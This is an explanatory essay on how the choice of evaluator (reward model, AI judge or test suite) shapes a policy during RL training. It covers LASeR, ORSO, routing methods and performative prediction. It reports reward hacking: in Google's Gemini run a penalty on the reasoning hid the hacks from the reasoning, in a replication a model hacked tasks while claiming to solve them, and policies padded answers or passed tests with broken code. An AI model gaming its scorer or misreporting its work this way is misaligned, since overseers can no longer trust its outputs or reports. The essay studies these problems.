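# Choosing an Evaluator When the Choice Changes What Is Evaluated

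## What is being chosen, and how does the choice change what gets evaluated?

Developers train a modern AI model partly by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *evaluator* is anything that scores those outputs, such as a person, a suite of automated tests, or a second AI model acting as judge. When several evaluators are available, the *selector* is the engineer or algorithm that decides which of them, or which blend, will score the policy next. This decision is difficult because the policy adapts to the score it gets, so the outputs that later serve as evidence about the choice are partly a result of it.

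Google ran into a small version of this while preparing its model Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. These shortcuts, called reward hacks, earn a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not feed into any production model. Over the run, features of the solutions that go with reward hacking rose by 26%, even though hacking-related wording in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, which on its own would look like success. The share of hacks that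 the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks one for one, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth.

Nobody was choosing between evaluators in that run, but suppose a selector had compared training with and without the penalty on the reasoning by counting how often the reasoning mentioned a hack. The selector would have picked the penalty. The count is this selector's *yardstick*, the measure of whether it chose well, and the penalty had changed how reliably the count indicated hacking.

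### The loop

The best-known way to train on scores uses a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a separate model to predict those marks, so that it can score any answer, including ones no person has read. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers a little more likely. The process repeats with each new batch of prompts. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most versions also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the model it started as.

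*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the reward model learned from 3,000 pairs of answers and each training step used 64 prompts with eight answers apiece. Three thousand pairs is a small sample of what people want, and reward models trained on such samples learn to give high scores to headers, lists and length. Policies then learn to produce these features even when the answers get no better. Teams respond by editing the reward model, which can mean adding a penalty, retraining on cleaner data, or combining several models. After each edit, a new evaluator scores a policy that was trained with the old one.

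Adding a selector turns this into a loop. The policy produces outputs, the current evaluator scores them, and training moves the policy towards high scores. The selector then uses the new outputs to pick the next evaluator.

Suppose a team training a coding assistant can score its programs with either an AI judge or a test suite. On the first batch of programs, the judge agrees with expert reviewers 90% of the time and the tests agree 80% of the time, so the team picks the judge. After some weeks, the assistant has learned to write confident explanations around mediocre code. On these new programs, the judge agrees with the experts only 70% of the time and the tests still agree 80% of the time, so the team switches to the tests. But that 80% was measured on programs written to score well with the judge. The assistant will now start writing programs to pass the tests, and the 80% is weak evidence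 of how well the tests would grade those.

The standard mathematical model of repeated choice is the *bandit problem*, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the one just played. A good strategy balances playing the machine that looks best against learning about the others. In LASeR, a method that picks among reward models during training, the arms are evaluators. The bandit problem fits this choice only loosely, however, because its textbook version assumes that each machine's odds are fixed. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) is about a related task, choosing among several agents that are still learning. The fixed-odds assumption fails there because each training update changes an agent's expected payoff, so the best agent at one stage may not be the best at the next.

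### Three channels from the choice to the later data

The channel through the policy has the best evidence, because experimenters can rerun training with one thing changed. Wang and colleagues chose four features of an answer (headers and bold type, list markers, a closing summary, a list of outside resources) and built eight edited reward models, each of which scored particular combinations of these features higher or lower than the original model did. They retrained a ninth model, the placebo, on the same pairs of texts, but with labels that left the original model's preferences unchanged. From each of six partly trained policies, they launched nine runs of 200 steps, one per reward model, with the same starting weights, random seed and order of prompts. Any difference between an edited run and its placebo run therefore comes from the edit.

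The policies mostly changed in ways that the team had forecast before training. The forecast needs only a sample of the current policy's answers, scored by the old and the new reward model. If the edit tends to favor the longer answers to the same prompt, length should rise. These forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes where the prediction agreed across the six starting policies, and they explained 82% of the size of the response. The edits also changed features they did not target. Two of the eight reward models rewarded summaries more and headers less, and under these two, answers grew much longer, with 48% and 30% reaching the maximum length. The team left both out of the main analysis under a rule fixed in advance, so the 82% describes only the other six edits.

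The more troubling result for a selector is that the ranking of edits can reverse during training. Wang and colleagues also ranked the edits by how much each widened or narrowed the gap between the reward model's score and the score of stronger judges. Over the first 30 steps, their forecast had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking, but by step 200 the ranking of the experimental edits had reversed. A selector that ran short trials and kept the winner would have kept the wrong edit. Three genuine upgrades of the reward model did hold their order throughout. A follow-up analysis, which the team labels exploratory, suggests that the reversal happened because the incentive an edit creates depends on the current policy. When the team recomputed the incentive on a later version of the policy, the incentive left by a cut in a feature's reward had grown or changed sign.

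Judges that do well on fixed tests can disappoint in training, possibly for a related reason. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two ways of training an AI judge and finds that the one with better results on a fixed set of answers is not generally the better source of reward once a policy trains against it. The shift in the policy's outputs may explain this, but the experiment does not isolate that effect. The two kinds of judge differ in more than one respect, and the preferences of the reference model that graded the outcome may have changed on unfamiliar answers. Other experiments that use a model as the reference face the same risk, because the model's grading standard can shift as the answers change.

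Changes to the training objective can alter a model's written reasoning even when they do not target it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with openly available models, found that adding a KL penalty produced a model that hacked its tasks while claiming in its reasoning to be solving them properly. The penalty was meant to keep the model close to its starting point, but it made the model's outputs harder to judge, much as the misplaced penalty did at Google. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the more general question of why training makes some traits more common, and offers a framework for measuring the separate pressures behind such changes.

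Some evaluators learn while the policy does, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several such designs. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model both writes the answers and judges them, so every update to the writer also changes the judge. Meta-Rewarding adds another judge that compares the model's judgments with one another, and it trains the model to judge as well as to write. Choosing such an evaluator therefore helps determine what it will become. A frozen evaluator has a different weakness, because its scores depend on the data it learned from and a changing policy can produce outputs outside the range of that data.

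*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested one form of the worry that a model trained on its own kind of writing will come to favour that writing as a judge. The study followed two families of open models from raw base model through two stages of further training, using the model at each stage both to write short stories and to judge them. Training made the stories more predictable. In one family, they became about a quarter less surprising per token, as measured by an outside model. Yet no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. The judges did become more susceptible to the length of a story and to the order in which the two stories appeared. The models were small and the task narrow, so this is weak evidence about large judges of code or reasoning, but it is a reason not to assume which way an evaluator will drift.

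A deployed system changes what its users do, and their behaviour supplies later data. Machine learning researchers study such effects under the name *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts a clear road sends drivers there, which congests it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending. When a bank's model rates a customer as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

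For an AI assistant, the people who adapt would be its users. They learn how to phrase requests, bring it different tasks, or tire of a style they once rated highly, and their new ratings train the next reward model. This is an extrapolation from roads and loans, and measurements are scarce even there. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying one predictive model after another and recording how the population responded. People also respond at very different speeds. Traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, while loan applicants can take years to work out what a bank's model rewards. If a selector reviews its choice after a day of training, it will see how the policy has adapted but miss nearly all of the public's response.

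### Outside drift and Goodhart's law

Many changes in the data are unrelated to the selector. When a new programming language becomes popular, a coding assistant gets new kinds of requests whichever evaluator was used to train it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish this outside drift from the effect of deployment, and their basic framework covers only the effect of deployment. They suggest that future work could handle both together using methods for nonstationary bandits, in which rewards change over time.

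In practice, we can tell them apart by asking what would have happened under a different choice. Comparing a single run before and after is not enough to show this. The placebo runs by Wang and colleagues provide the needed comparison. The comparison run at Google provides a less clean one, in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring and hack-related wording stayed roughly constant. The human channel has no comparison as clean as these, because a company has one public and cannot easily show half of it a different history.

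What a selector should do depends on why the data changed. If the change came from outside, it is enough to retest all the evaluators on recent data. If the selector's own choice caused the change, retesting is not enough, because it compares the other evaluators on outputs shaped by the one now in use.

Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," describes some of the same cases. For example, a policy may pad its answers because the reward model scores longer ones higher. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model predicting students' success counts the books in the house. But they don't treat performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law. The traffic case shows why, since the drivers who fill the recommended road are trying to get home, not to game the prediction.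 The effect can also be beneficial. Some American school districts predict which students may not graduate so that they can help them, and they hope this help will make the predictions wrong.

Choosing an evaluator can change what gets evaluated even when the policy doesn't game it. An evaluator may teach a policy to write better programs, leaving hard, subtle errors on which a different evaluator would now do better. The selector's choice has then made its earlier comparison of the evaluators out of date, even though no measure has been corrupted.

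### What is established and what is an application

The results on RLHF, bandit problems and performative prediction do not depend on their application to evaluators. The experiments on edited reward models are direct evidence that changing an evaluator changes a policy's later outputs. Whether the selector's choice can be treated as the "deployed model" of performative prediction needs checking case by case. Much of the theory assumes a choice that can vary smoothly, such as the numerical settings of a predictive model. The weights in a blend of evaluators can vary this way, but a pick from three separate judges cannot. The basic theory also assumes that the same choice always produces the same data, which may not hold for a policy whose weights carry the effects of earlier training.

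No paper known as of December 2026 states the problem of evaluator selection in exactly this form. The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues links performative prediction to adversarial attacks, fairness, reinforcement learning and other fields, but does not mention evaluator selection. The nearest formulation is in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A bandit algorithm picks a set of rewards for a model that solves problems and another that audits it, lets both adapt, and judges the rewards by how the models then behave. The algorithm chooses the size of the reward for each outcome, and a person decides beforehand how to measure the results. A selector choosing among AI judges may have neither stable options nor a measure set by a person, because the judges can change between rounds and the measure may be another model.

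## How do training systems choose a reward source?

Existing selectors differ most in how they judge their own choices. LASeR checks how closely the policy fits the labels of the reward model it picked. ORSO, a method from robotics, checks how well the robot then performs a separate task. A poor reward model whose labels are easy to fit can score well on LASeR's measure. ORSO's measure would detect the problem, provided someone has specified the task well.

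### LASeR step by step

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, with a pool of four reward models. Each is itself a chat model, and its score for an answer is the log-probability it assigns to that text. Training makes about ten passes over the prompts in batches of 16, and one of the four reward models scores all the answers in a given batch.

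The selector chooses that model based on a description of the batch. The policy reads each prompt, and its internal representation of the last token is a list of 4,096 numbers. The average of these lists over the batch is the context vector, c. Because the policy produces the numbers, the same prompts will give a different context vector later in training.

A bandit algorithm called LinUCB then gives each reward model k the value

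c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c)

and picks the model with the highest value. The weights θₖ come from earlier batches, so the first term is the payoff that the selector predicts for model k on prompts like these. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₖ records the contexts in which the selector has already used model k, and the bonus shrinks as similar contexts accumulate. The constant α sets how much the selector explores.

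Next, the policy writes 30 answers to each prompt and the chosen reward model scores them. The program draws ten random pairs of answers per prompt and marks the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The policy trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

After the training step, the selector receives the negative of the training loss as its payoff, rescaled so that the 20th percentile of past payoffs becomes 0 and the 80th becomes 1. For the reward model it used, the selector adds ccᵀ to Aₖ, adds the payoff times c to a running total bₖ, and computes new weights θₖ = Aₖ⁻¹bₖ. The estimates for the other three reward models don't change, even though the policy has changed since the selector last tried them.

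### What LASeR achieved

Nguyen and colleagues tested LASeR on commonsense questions (StrategyQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU). Its average accuracy was 76.32%, 2.67 points above an ensemble that averages the scores of all four reward models. It was also 1.45 points above training with only the reward model in the pool that ranks highest on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Training with another model in the pool, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, gave slightly better results than training with the top-ranked one, and LASeR's lead over it was 1.2 points. An ensemble that trains only on the pairs where the reward models agree most came within 0.9 points of LASeR. Over five repeated runs, LASeR's accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.3 points on each benchmark, so its lead over the top-ranked model is probably not due to chance.

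An AI judge preferred LASeR's answers to the score ensemble's 73% of the time on open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It preferred LASeR's answers 56% of the time when the comparison was with the leaderboard's top-ranked reward model. LASeR also trained in about half the time the ensemble took, because only one reward model scores each batch.

To test robustness, the team added random noise to the reward models' scores. At a noise level of 0.3, LASeR lost 0.55 points on GSM8K, while a baseline that used the reward models in a fixed order lost 1.6. In another test, the team added text-quality metrics that correlate poorly with human judgments to the pool. LASeR lost 0.13 points, while the fixed-order baseline lost 2.15.

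Nguyen and colleagues measured conflict between reward models but did not vary it experimentally. On MMLU answers, Qwen's preferences matched those of Zephyr, the highest-ranked of the four on the leaderboard, with an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is complete agreement. With OLMo, the weakest of the four at reasoning, the score was 0.43. They suggest that averaging such conflicting scores produces poor training pairs, which would explain why the ensemble did badly. This is plausible, but the ensemble also differs from LASeR in other ways.

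Adapting the selector to the changing policy may have mattered little in these runs. The team froze a selector that had finished learning on WildChat and used it to train a fresh policy on the reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 76.24%, almost the same as before. The selector may mostly have learned which reward model suits which kind of prompt. On WildChat, it used Qwen for about half of the mathematical prompts, and used OLMo and Eurus, the fourth model, more often for creative writing.

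### Does a low loss mean good labels?

Nguyen and colleagues read a low loss as a sign that the reward model ranks answers informatively and consistently. But the loss could also be low because the reward model agrees with the policy, whether or not the two are right. For a single pair of answers, the DPO loss is

log(1 + e^(−βm))

where β is a positive constant. The margin m compares the two answers on a log scale: it is how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one since the end of the previous pass.

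The policy generated both answers and they were paired at random, so the reward model determines only which one is labelled as preferred. Reversing that label reverses the sign of m. If βm is 1 under one label, the loss is 0.31, and under the opposite label it is 1.31. This calculation does not depend on which answer is better. The loss is lower when the reward model prefers the answer that the policy has already moved towards. Because the policy moved that way under the reward models that the selector picked earlier in the pass, those picked often in the recent past should have an advantage.

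Two details of the method affect the size of this advantage. At the start of each pass, m is zero and the loss is 0.69 for either label, so the advantage has to build up again. The selector also receives the loss only after the policy has trained on the batch, which lowers the loss further for labels that are easy to learn. On the reasoning tasks, the loss has a second term, which is lower when the policy already gives the preferred answer a high probability. A reward model therefore gains just by preferring answers the policy was already likely to write. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the selector might spuriously favour a reward model built from the same model as the policy, and they leave the problem to future work.

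Agreement with the policy can still be evidence of quality. A reward model that labels at random will disagree with the policy on half the pairs, so its loss will average 0.81 (the mean of 0.31 and 1.31), which is worse than 0.69. This fits LASeR's good results with noisy scores. Before this training, Llama-3-8B already tends to give the better of two answers a slightly higher probability, so a reward model that agrees with it will be right more often than not. But when the policy is systematically wrong, a low loss shows agreement without showing quality. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, a reward model that favors padding will produce a low loss, and noise tests cannot detect this.

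One experiment offers weak evidence that training loss tracks whether answers are correct. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the loss with a payoff based on whether the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong, judged against known correct answers. Average accuracy fell to 73.9%, below what the leaderboard's top choice achieved alone. But this payoff is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, so many pairs may have given the selector no useful information. The drop is therefore a reason to doubt this particular payoff.

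Wu and Lu (2025) tested this more directly in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, which introduced a successor to LASeR called BayesianRouter. They replayed 2,939 pairs of answers with known human preferences and let different selectors choose which of four reward models would label each pair. They had removed the pairs that all four models got wrong, so a perfect selector would score 100%. Choosing at random gave the right label 84.5% of the time, LASeR 85.5%, and BayesianRouter 85.7% when it learned only from the training loss. Always using the best single reward model gave 87.7%, and a selector trained in advance on other human-labelled pairs gave 87.9%. Letting this pretrained selector also learn from the training loss raised its accuracy to 88.2%.

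So the loss carried some information about correctness, but less than a selector would get by finding the best reward model and staying with it. This is partly because some pairs are harder than others, so a reward model can get a poor payoff just because it received hard ones. When Wu and Lu compared the chosen model's loss with the average loss of all four on the same pair, accuracy rose to 87.7%, but this required running every reward model. The pairs in this replay were also fixed, so it did not test the case where agreement with the policy would be most misleading, when the policy fills the pairs with its own mistakes.

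### ORSO and the separate task reward

Reinforcement learning often works poorly when success is rare, because the policy gets almost no signal to learn from. Engineers then add a shaping reward, which is easier to earn and meant to guide learning. A robot looking for an exit might earn points for avoiding obstacles, but it can avoid every obstacle without ever finding the exit.

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) selects among candidate shaping rewards during training. GPT-4 writes the candidates as code, and ORSO starts a separate policy for each one. In each round, ORSO picks a candidate and trains its policy, typically for a hundredth of a normal training run. It then scores the policy on the original task reward, such as running speed, and updates its estimates. At the end, it returns the policy with the highest task reward, along with the shaping reward that produced it.

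The theoretical guarantee concerns the version that uses D³RB, an algorithm for dividing effort among learners that are still improving. Regret here means the shortfall in task reward against the best possible policy, added up over rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret from training any one candidate over T rounds is at most

6d√(n + 1) + 5c√((n + 1) ln(K ln T / δ))

where n is the number of rounds the best candidate has received, K is the number of candidates and c is a constant. The coefficient d is the best candidate's own accumulated regret divided by √n, or a small fixed minimum if that is larger. In other words, the selector does not waste much more on a bad candidate than the best candidate costs while it is learning.

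This holds only if the same candidate leads in total reward whenever all candidates have had the same amount of training, and if that candidate's average performance keeps rising. A reward that starts slowly and overtakes its rivals later breaks the first condition. This can happen with language models, as it did when the ranking of the edited reward models reversed by step 200. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that early performance can mislead.

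In tests on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to manipulating objects with a robot hand, ORSO matched or beat shaping rewards written by human experts. At the largest training budget, it achieved 56% more task reward than the usual approach, which trains every candidate for the same amount of time. It could also match the policies trained on the experts' rewards about as fast as the usual approach running on eight graphics processors at once. Even very simple selection rules beat equal training, though D³RB was the best on average. On one task, ORSO still found a good reward when it had 96 candidates to choose from.

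ORSO avoids the problem with LASeR's payoff in two ways. It measures every candidate by the same task reward, and it trains a separate policy for each candidate, so training one does not change the outputs used to judge another. LASeR trains only one policy, so each reward model starts with a policy already shaped by the previous ones. Training separate policies is practical for small simulated robots but would take a great deal of compute for large language models.

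The main limitation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to define the task reward. Speed is easy to measure, but a "nice" way of walking is not. They suggest learning the task reward from human preferences or using a model that judges video. In either case, the task reward would be another evaluator that could be wrong.

### Internal and external yardsticks

An *internal* yardstick uses the chosen evaluator's own scores or labels, as LASeR's loss does. An *external* yardstick applies the same rule whichever evaluator the selector picks, as ORSO's task reward does. This prevents an evaluator from looking good merely because the policy agrees with it. The choice of evaluator can still affect the result, because the outputs being scored come from a policy which that evaluator trained.

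When no simple task reward exists, developers can use a stronger judge as the external standard. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses one model to check answers against a list of criteria and supply the training reward, and a second, "golden" verifier to grade the policy's answers to held-out prompts. The paper cautions that a verdict can agree with the golden verifier and still be wrong.

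Even when the measure is external, someone must decide what it covers. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied methods for the related problem of choosing and weighting training data. It ranked the same nine trained models by two summary scores, one weighted towards mathematics and one balanced across mathematics, logic and science. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so methods that ranked high on one score tended to rank low on the other.

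### Routing among reward models and judges

Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter combines an internal measure with earlier external evidence. It picks a reward model for each pair of answers, while LASeR picks one for a whole batch, and it uses the answers as well as the prompt to choose. Before training, it learns from about 50,000 human-labelled pairs which reward models tend to be right on which material. It starts with these estimates and updates them during training, using the DPO loss relative to the batch average.

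The router explores by Thompson sampling, which draws a payoff for each reward model from the current distribution of plausible values and picks the model with the highest draw. Wu and Lu had found that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. They attribute this to scarce observations and similar contexts. The DPO loss gives an advantage to recently favoured reward models, which may also have contributed, but they did not test that.

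BayesianRouter scored higher on all five benchmarks than any reward model in its pool used alone. On GSM8K, it reached 75.7%, against 74.5% for the best single model. In the same experiments, LASeR scored lower than the best single model on all five benchmarks, although Nguyen and colleagues had found that it scored higher on all three of their reasoning benchmarks. The two teams used different reward models and starting policies, so LASeR's advantage may depend on the pool it chooses from.

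A lead of about one point also needs many repeated runs to be convincing. Liang and colleagues compared 13 ways of choosing or weighting training data, running each one 12 times. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 7.8 points, but none of the three methods that adapted the mix of subjects during training clearly improved on a fixed, equal mix. Liang and colleagues point out that a prompt's usefulness changes as the policy learns, so the signal guiding such methods is noisy and partly a product of the training. The same is true of the payoff in LASeR.

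Some systems blend rewards instead of picking one. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights during training and reports better trade-offs between objectives than with fixed weights. *SAW* (2026) adjusts the weights to the stage of training because a policy learns different objectives at different speeds. Earlier weights helped determine what the policy has learned so far, so the new weights depend partly on the selector's own past choices.

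Cost is often the main reason to choose one AI judge over another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that judges that reason step by step are much more accurate on mathematics and code. On simpler evaluations, the reasoning helps little or even hurts, and it costs far more. Their router, RACER, chooses between a reasoning and a non-reasoning judge within a fixed budget. Its performance is measured by accuracy, an external standard. RACER also allows for changes in the data by planning for the worst case within a set distance of the original data. That distance is the same whichever judge the router picks, so the method protects against drift in general but does not model drift that the choice of judge might cause.

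### Choosing human teachers and what they label

People who supply feedback also differ in reliability and price. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a method that picks the teacher whose answer should improve the reward model most at each step. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also consider when to ask at all. In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a student whose interests it does not know. Each day it can either recommend a conference or ask a professor which of two kinds of paper is more relevant.

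They model a professor's answers with a standard formula. The probability of preferring item i to item j is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(Uᵢ − Uⱼ)))

where U is an item's true value to the student and β is the professor's reliability. At β = 0 the answers are random, and at high β they are almost always right. Surprisingly, the most reliable teacher is not always the most useful. With β = 50, a professor will nearly always prefer the better item whether it is better by one point or by three. With β = 0.5, the professor prefers it 62% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, so repeated answers reveal the size of the difference. The system sometimes needs that size to choose between two conferences that offer different mixtures of papers.

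In tests on 20 such problems, a selector that could choose its teacher earned more than a version given random teachers, which usually failed to find the best conference. In a second example, about testing COVID-19 vaccines, a baseline that gave out vaccines and never paid for a test earned slightly more than the selector, but it had no way to learn which vaccine worked best.

Success here means the student's true benefit minus the cost of asking. Freedman and colleagues assume that the true values stay fixed and that all teachers share them, so a question changes only what the system knows. Similarly, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method that chooses conversations and teachers together, using a statistical measure of how much the teachers' answers would reduce uncertainty about the reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning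 from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many such methods assume a teacher is equally expert in every context. That assumption becomes harder to defend if the policy is learning, because its remaining mistakes may be subtler.

With a limited budget, a training system must also choose what to label. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks people only about the decisions on which the learning agent is most uncertain. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, study the problem on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Their selector can reveal the reward in only a limited number of situations, and a policy then learns from the partly labelled record. They judge the selector by how well this policy performs under the true reward.

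Trying every possible set of labels is impractical, so one method from Chaudhari and colleagues adds labels one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the resulting policy. The resulting set is often close to the best possible one. The most valuable labels mark the route to the goal or show how to get back to it after a mistake. Because the recorded data never changes, the researchers can compare two sets of labels on the same data. A selector that steers a policy while it learns has no such fixed record unless it keeps separate copies of the policy, as ORSO does.

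| Method | Options | Yardstick | Does the yardstick depend on the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASeR, Nguyen and colleagues | One of four reward models per batch | Negative training loss | Yes: the chosen model's labels enter the loss |
| BayesianRouter, Wu and Lu | One of four reward models per pair of answers | Negative training loss, starting from estimates based on human labels | Yes for the loss, no for the starting estimates |
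| ORSO, Zhang and colleagues | Shaping rewards, each with its own policy | Separate task reward | No, but it scores behaviour that the choice produced |
| RACER, Zhang and colleagues | A reasoning or a non-reasoning judge | Accuracy within a cost budget | No |
| Active Teacher Selection, Freedman and colleagues | Teachers of different reliability and cost | True benefit minus the cost of asking | No: the true values stay fixed |
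| Reward selection under limited feedback, Chaudhari and colleagues | Situations in which to reveal the reward | Performance under the true reward | No, and the recorded data stay fixed too |

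## How can the selection problem be stated exactly?

A selector can measure how often each evaluator is wrong about the policy's current outputs, but that error rate can change once the policy has trained on the evaluator. Ranking evaluators by their error rates before training can therefore give a different order than ranking them by their error rates afterward. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines both quantities exactly for predictive models, so the definitions need some adaptation before they apply to evaluators.

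### Two kinds of risk and two kinds of solution

Let θ stand for the choice. For Perdomo and colleagues, it is the list of numbers that fixes a predictive model. A data point z is one case together with its outcome, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases come from one fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces that distribution with a *distribution map* D, which gives the distribution of data that results from each θ. If a bank set interest rates with model θ, D(θ) would be the resulting distribution of applicants and defaults.

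The *performative risk* of a choice is its expected loss on the data that this same choice produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ)

The *decoupled risk* allows one choice to produce the data and another to face the test:

DPR(θ, θ′) = average of ℓ(z; θ′) when z comes from D(θ)

The choice that produces the data comes first here, as in the original paper. Some later papers reverse the order.

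A choice θ is *performatively stable* if no alternative has lower risk on the data that θ produces, meaning DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every θ′. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative has lower risk when each choice is evaluated on the data it produces, meaning PR(θ) ≤ PR(θ′) for every θ′. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither property implies the other in general.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describes a test that involves collecting data under the current model, finding the model that fits those data best, and seeing whether it does better than the current one. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the choice that produced them. Those data generally can't confirm that the choice is optimal, since they don't show what would have happened under any other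 choice.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each flip, a forecaster sees a signal X, which is either +1 or −1, and predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability of heads is

½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the effect the signal would have anyway and ε is the strength of the coin's response to the forecast. In the general theory, ε stands for the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, a bound on how far the data distribution moves per unit change in θ. For this coin, the two meanings coincide. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

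If the coin responds to θ and we score a forecaster who uses θ′, the expected loss works out to

DPR(θ, θ′) = ¼ − 2(μ + εθ)θ′ + θ′²

For a given θ, this is lowest at θ′ = μ + εθ. A stable forecast must be the best forecast for its own data, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimum, we have to set θ′ equal to θ before minimising, because changing the forecast also changes the coin:

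PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable value is 0.25 and the optimal value is 0.333. When the signal is +1, the stable forecaster predicts heads with probability 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecaster predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads about 77% of the time. The optimal forecast is inaccurate, but its expected loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because exaggerating makes the coin more predictable.

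A forecaster at the optimum who looked only at recent flips would want to correct the error. Predicting 77% would have given a loss of 0.179 on those flips. But after the correction, the coin would respond to the weaker forecast, and the loss would be 0.186, which is worse than before the correction.

### Putting evaluators in the place of models

For evaluator selection, let the choice be a weight w between 0 and 1. Evaluator A scores each output with probability w, and evaluator B scores it with probability 1 − w. The policy adapts to this choice, as drivers or loan applicants do in the original theory. D(w) is the distribution of the policy's outputs after it has adapted to w.

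Each data point consists of a prompt, an output and a trusted label that marks the output as acceptable or not. The loss is 1 if the evaluator that scores the output disagrees with the label and 0 if it agrees, so the average loss is an error rate. A low error rate means that the evaluator judges the policy's outputs accurately, but the policy may still be bad, because obvious nonsense is easy to judge.

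Parts of this translation already exist in work on RLHF. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines the loss of a reward model on the outputs of a policy other than the one that supplied its training data, which is decoupled risk under another name. The paper shows that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs will generally not produce the best available reward model for a later policy's outputs, because a reward model of limited size can't match human preferences everywhere, and the errors that matter least on the starting policy's outputs may matter most on the later policy's.

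They also estimate the decoupled risk without collecting new labels. They weight each old pair of answers by how much more likely the new policy is to write those answers than the old policy was. This gives the right average in theory, but the weights can vary enormously, so they raise each weight to the power 0.001, which brings nearly all of them close to 1.

When the team retrained the reward model with these weights during training, the share of summaries that a larger reward model judged better than a reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. But the method also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from a more recent version of the policy. In a comparison with one run per method, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. The definition of decoupled risk is sound, but these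 results are only modest evidence that old labels are enough to estimate it.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the performative risk of an evaluator. It treats reward design as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a policy on a given reward, and the outer problem is to adjust the reward until it agrees with people's preferences among the behaviours of the policy trained on it. The data in the outer problem therefore depend on the reward, just as D(θ) depends on θ.

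Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the usual RLHF procedure ignores this dependence. It collects comparisons from the latest policy, fits a new reward model to them as if they were fixed data, and trains again. In the terms defined above, this procedure can converge only to a stable reward model, whereas *PARL* searches for a performatively optimal one. On simulated robot tasks, *PARL* needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods.

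### Two evaluators that take turns looking better

This example uses the coding assistant again, with invented numbers. A is the AI judge and B is the test suite. After training on the judge, the policy writes poor code that the judge scores highly but the tests still catch. After training on the tests, the policy passes them with code that doesn't really work, and the judge detects somewhat more of these failures than the tests do.

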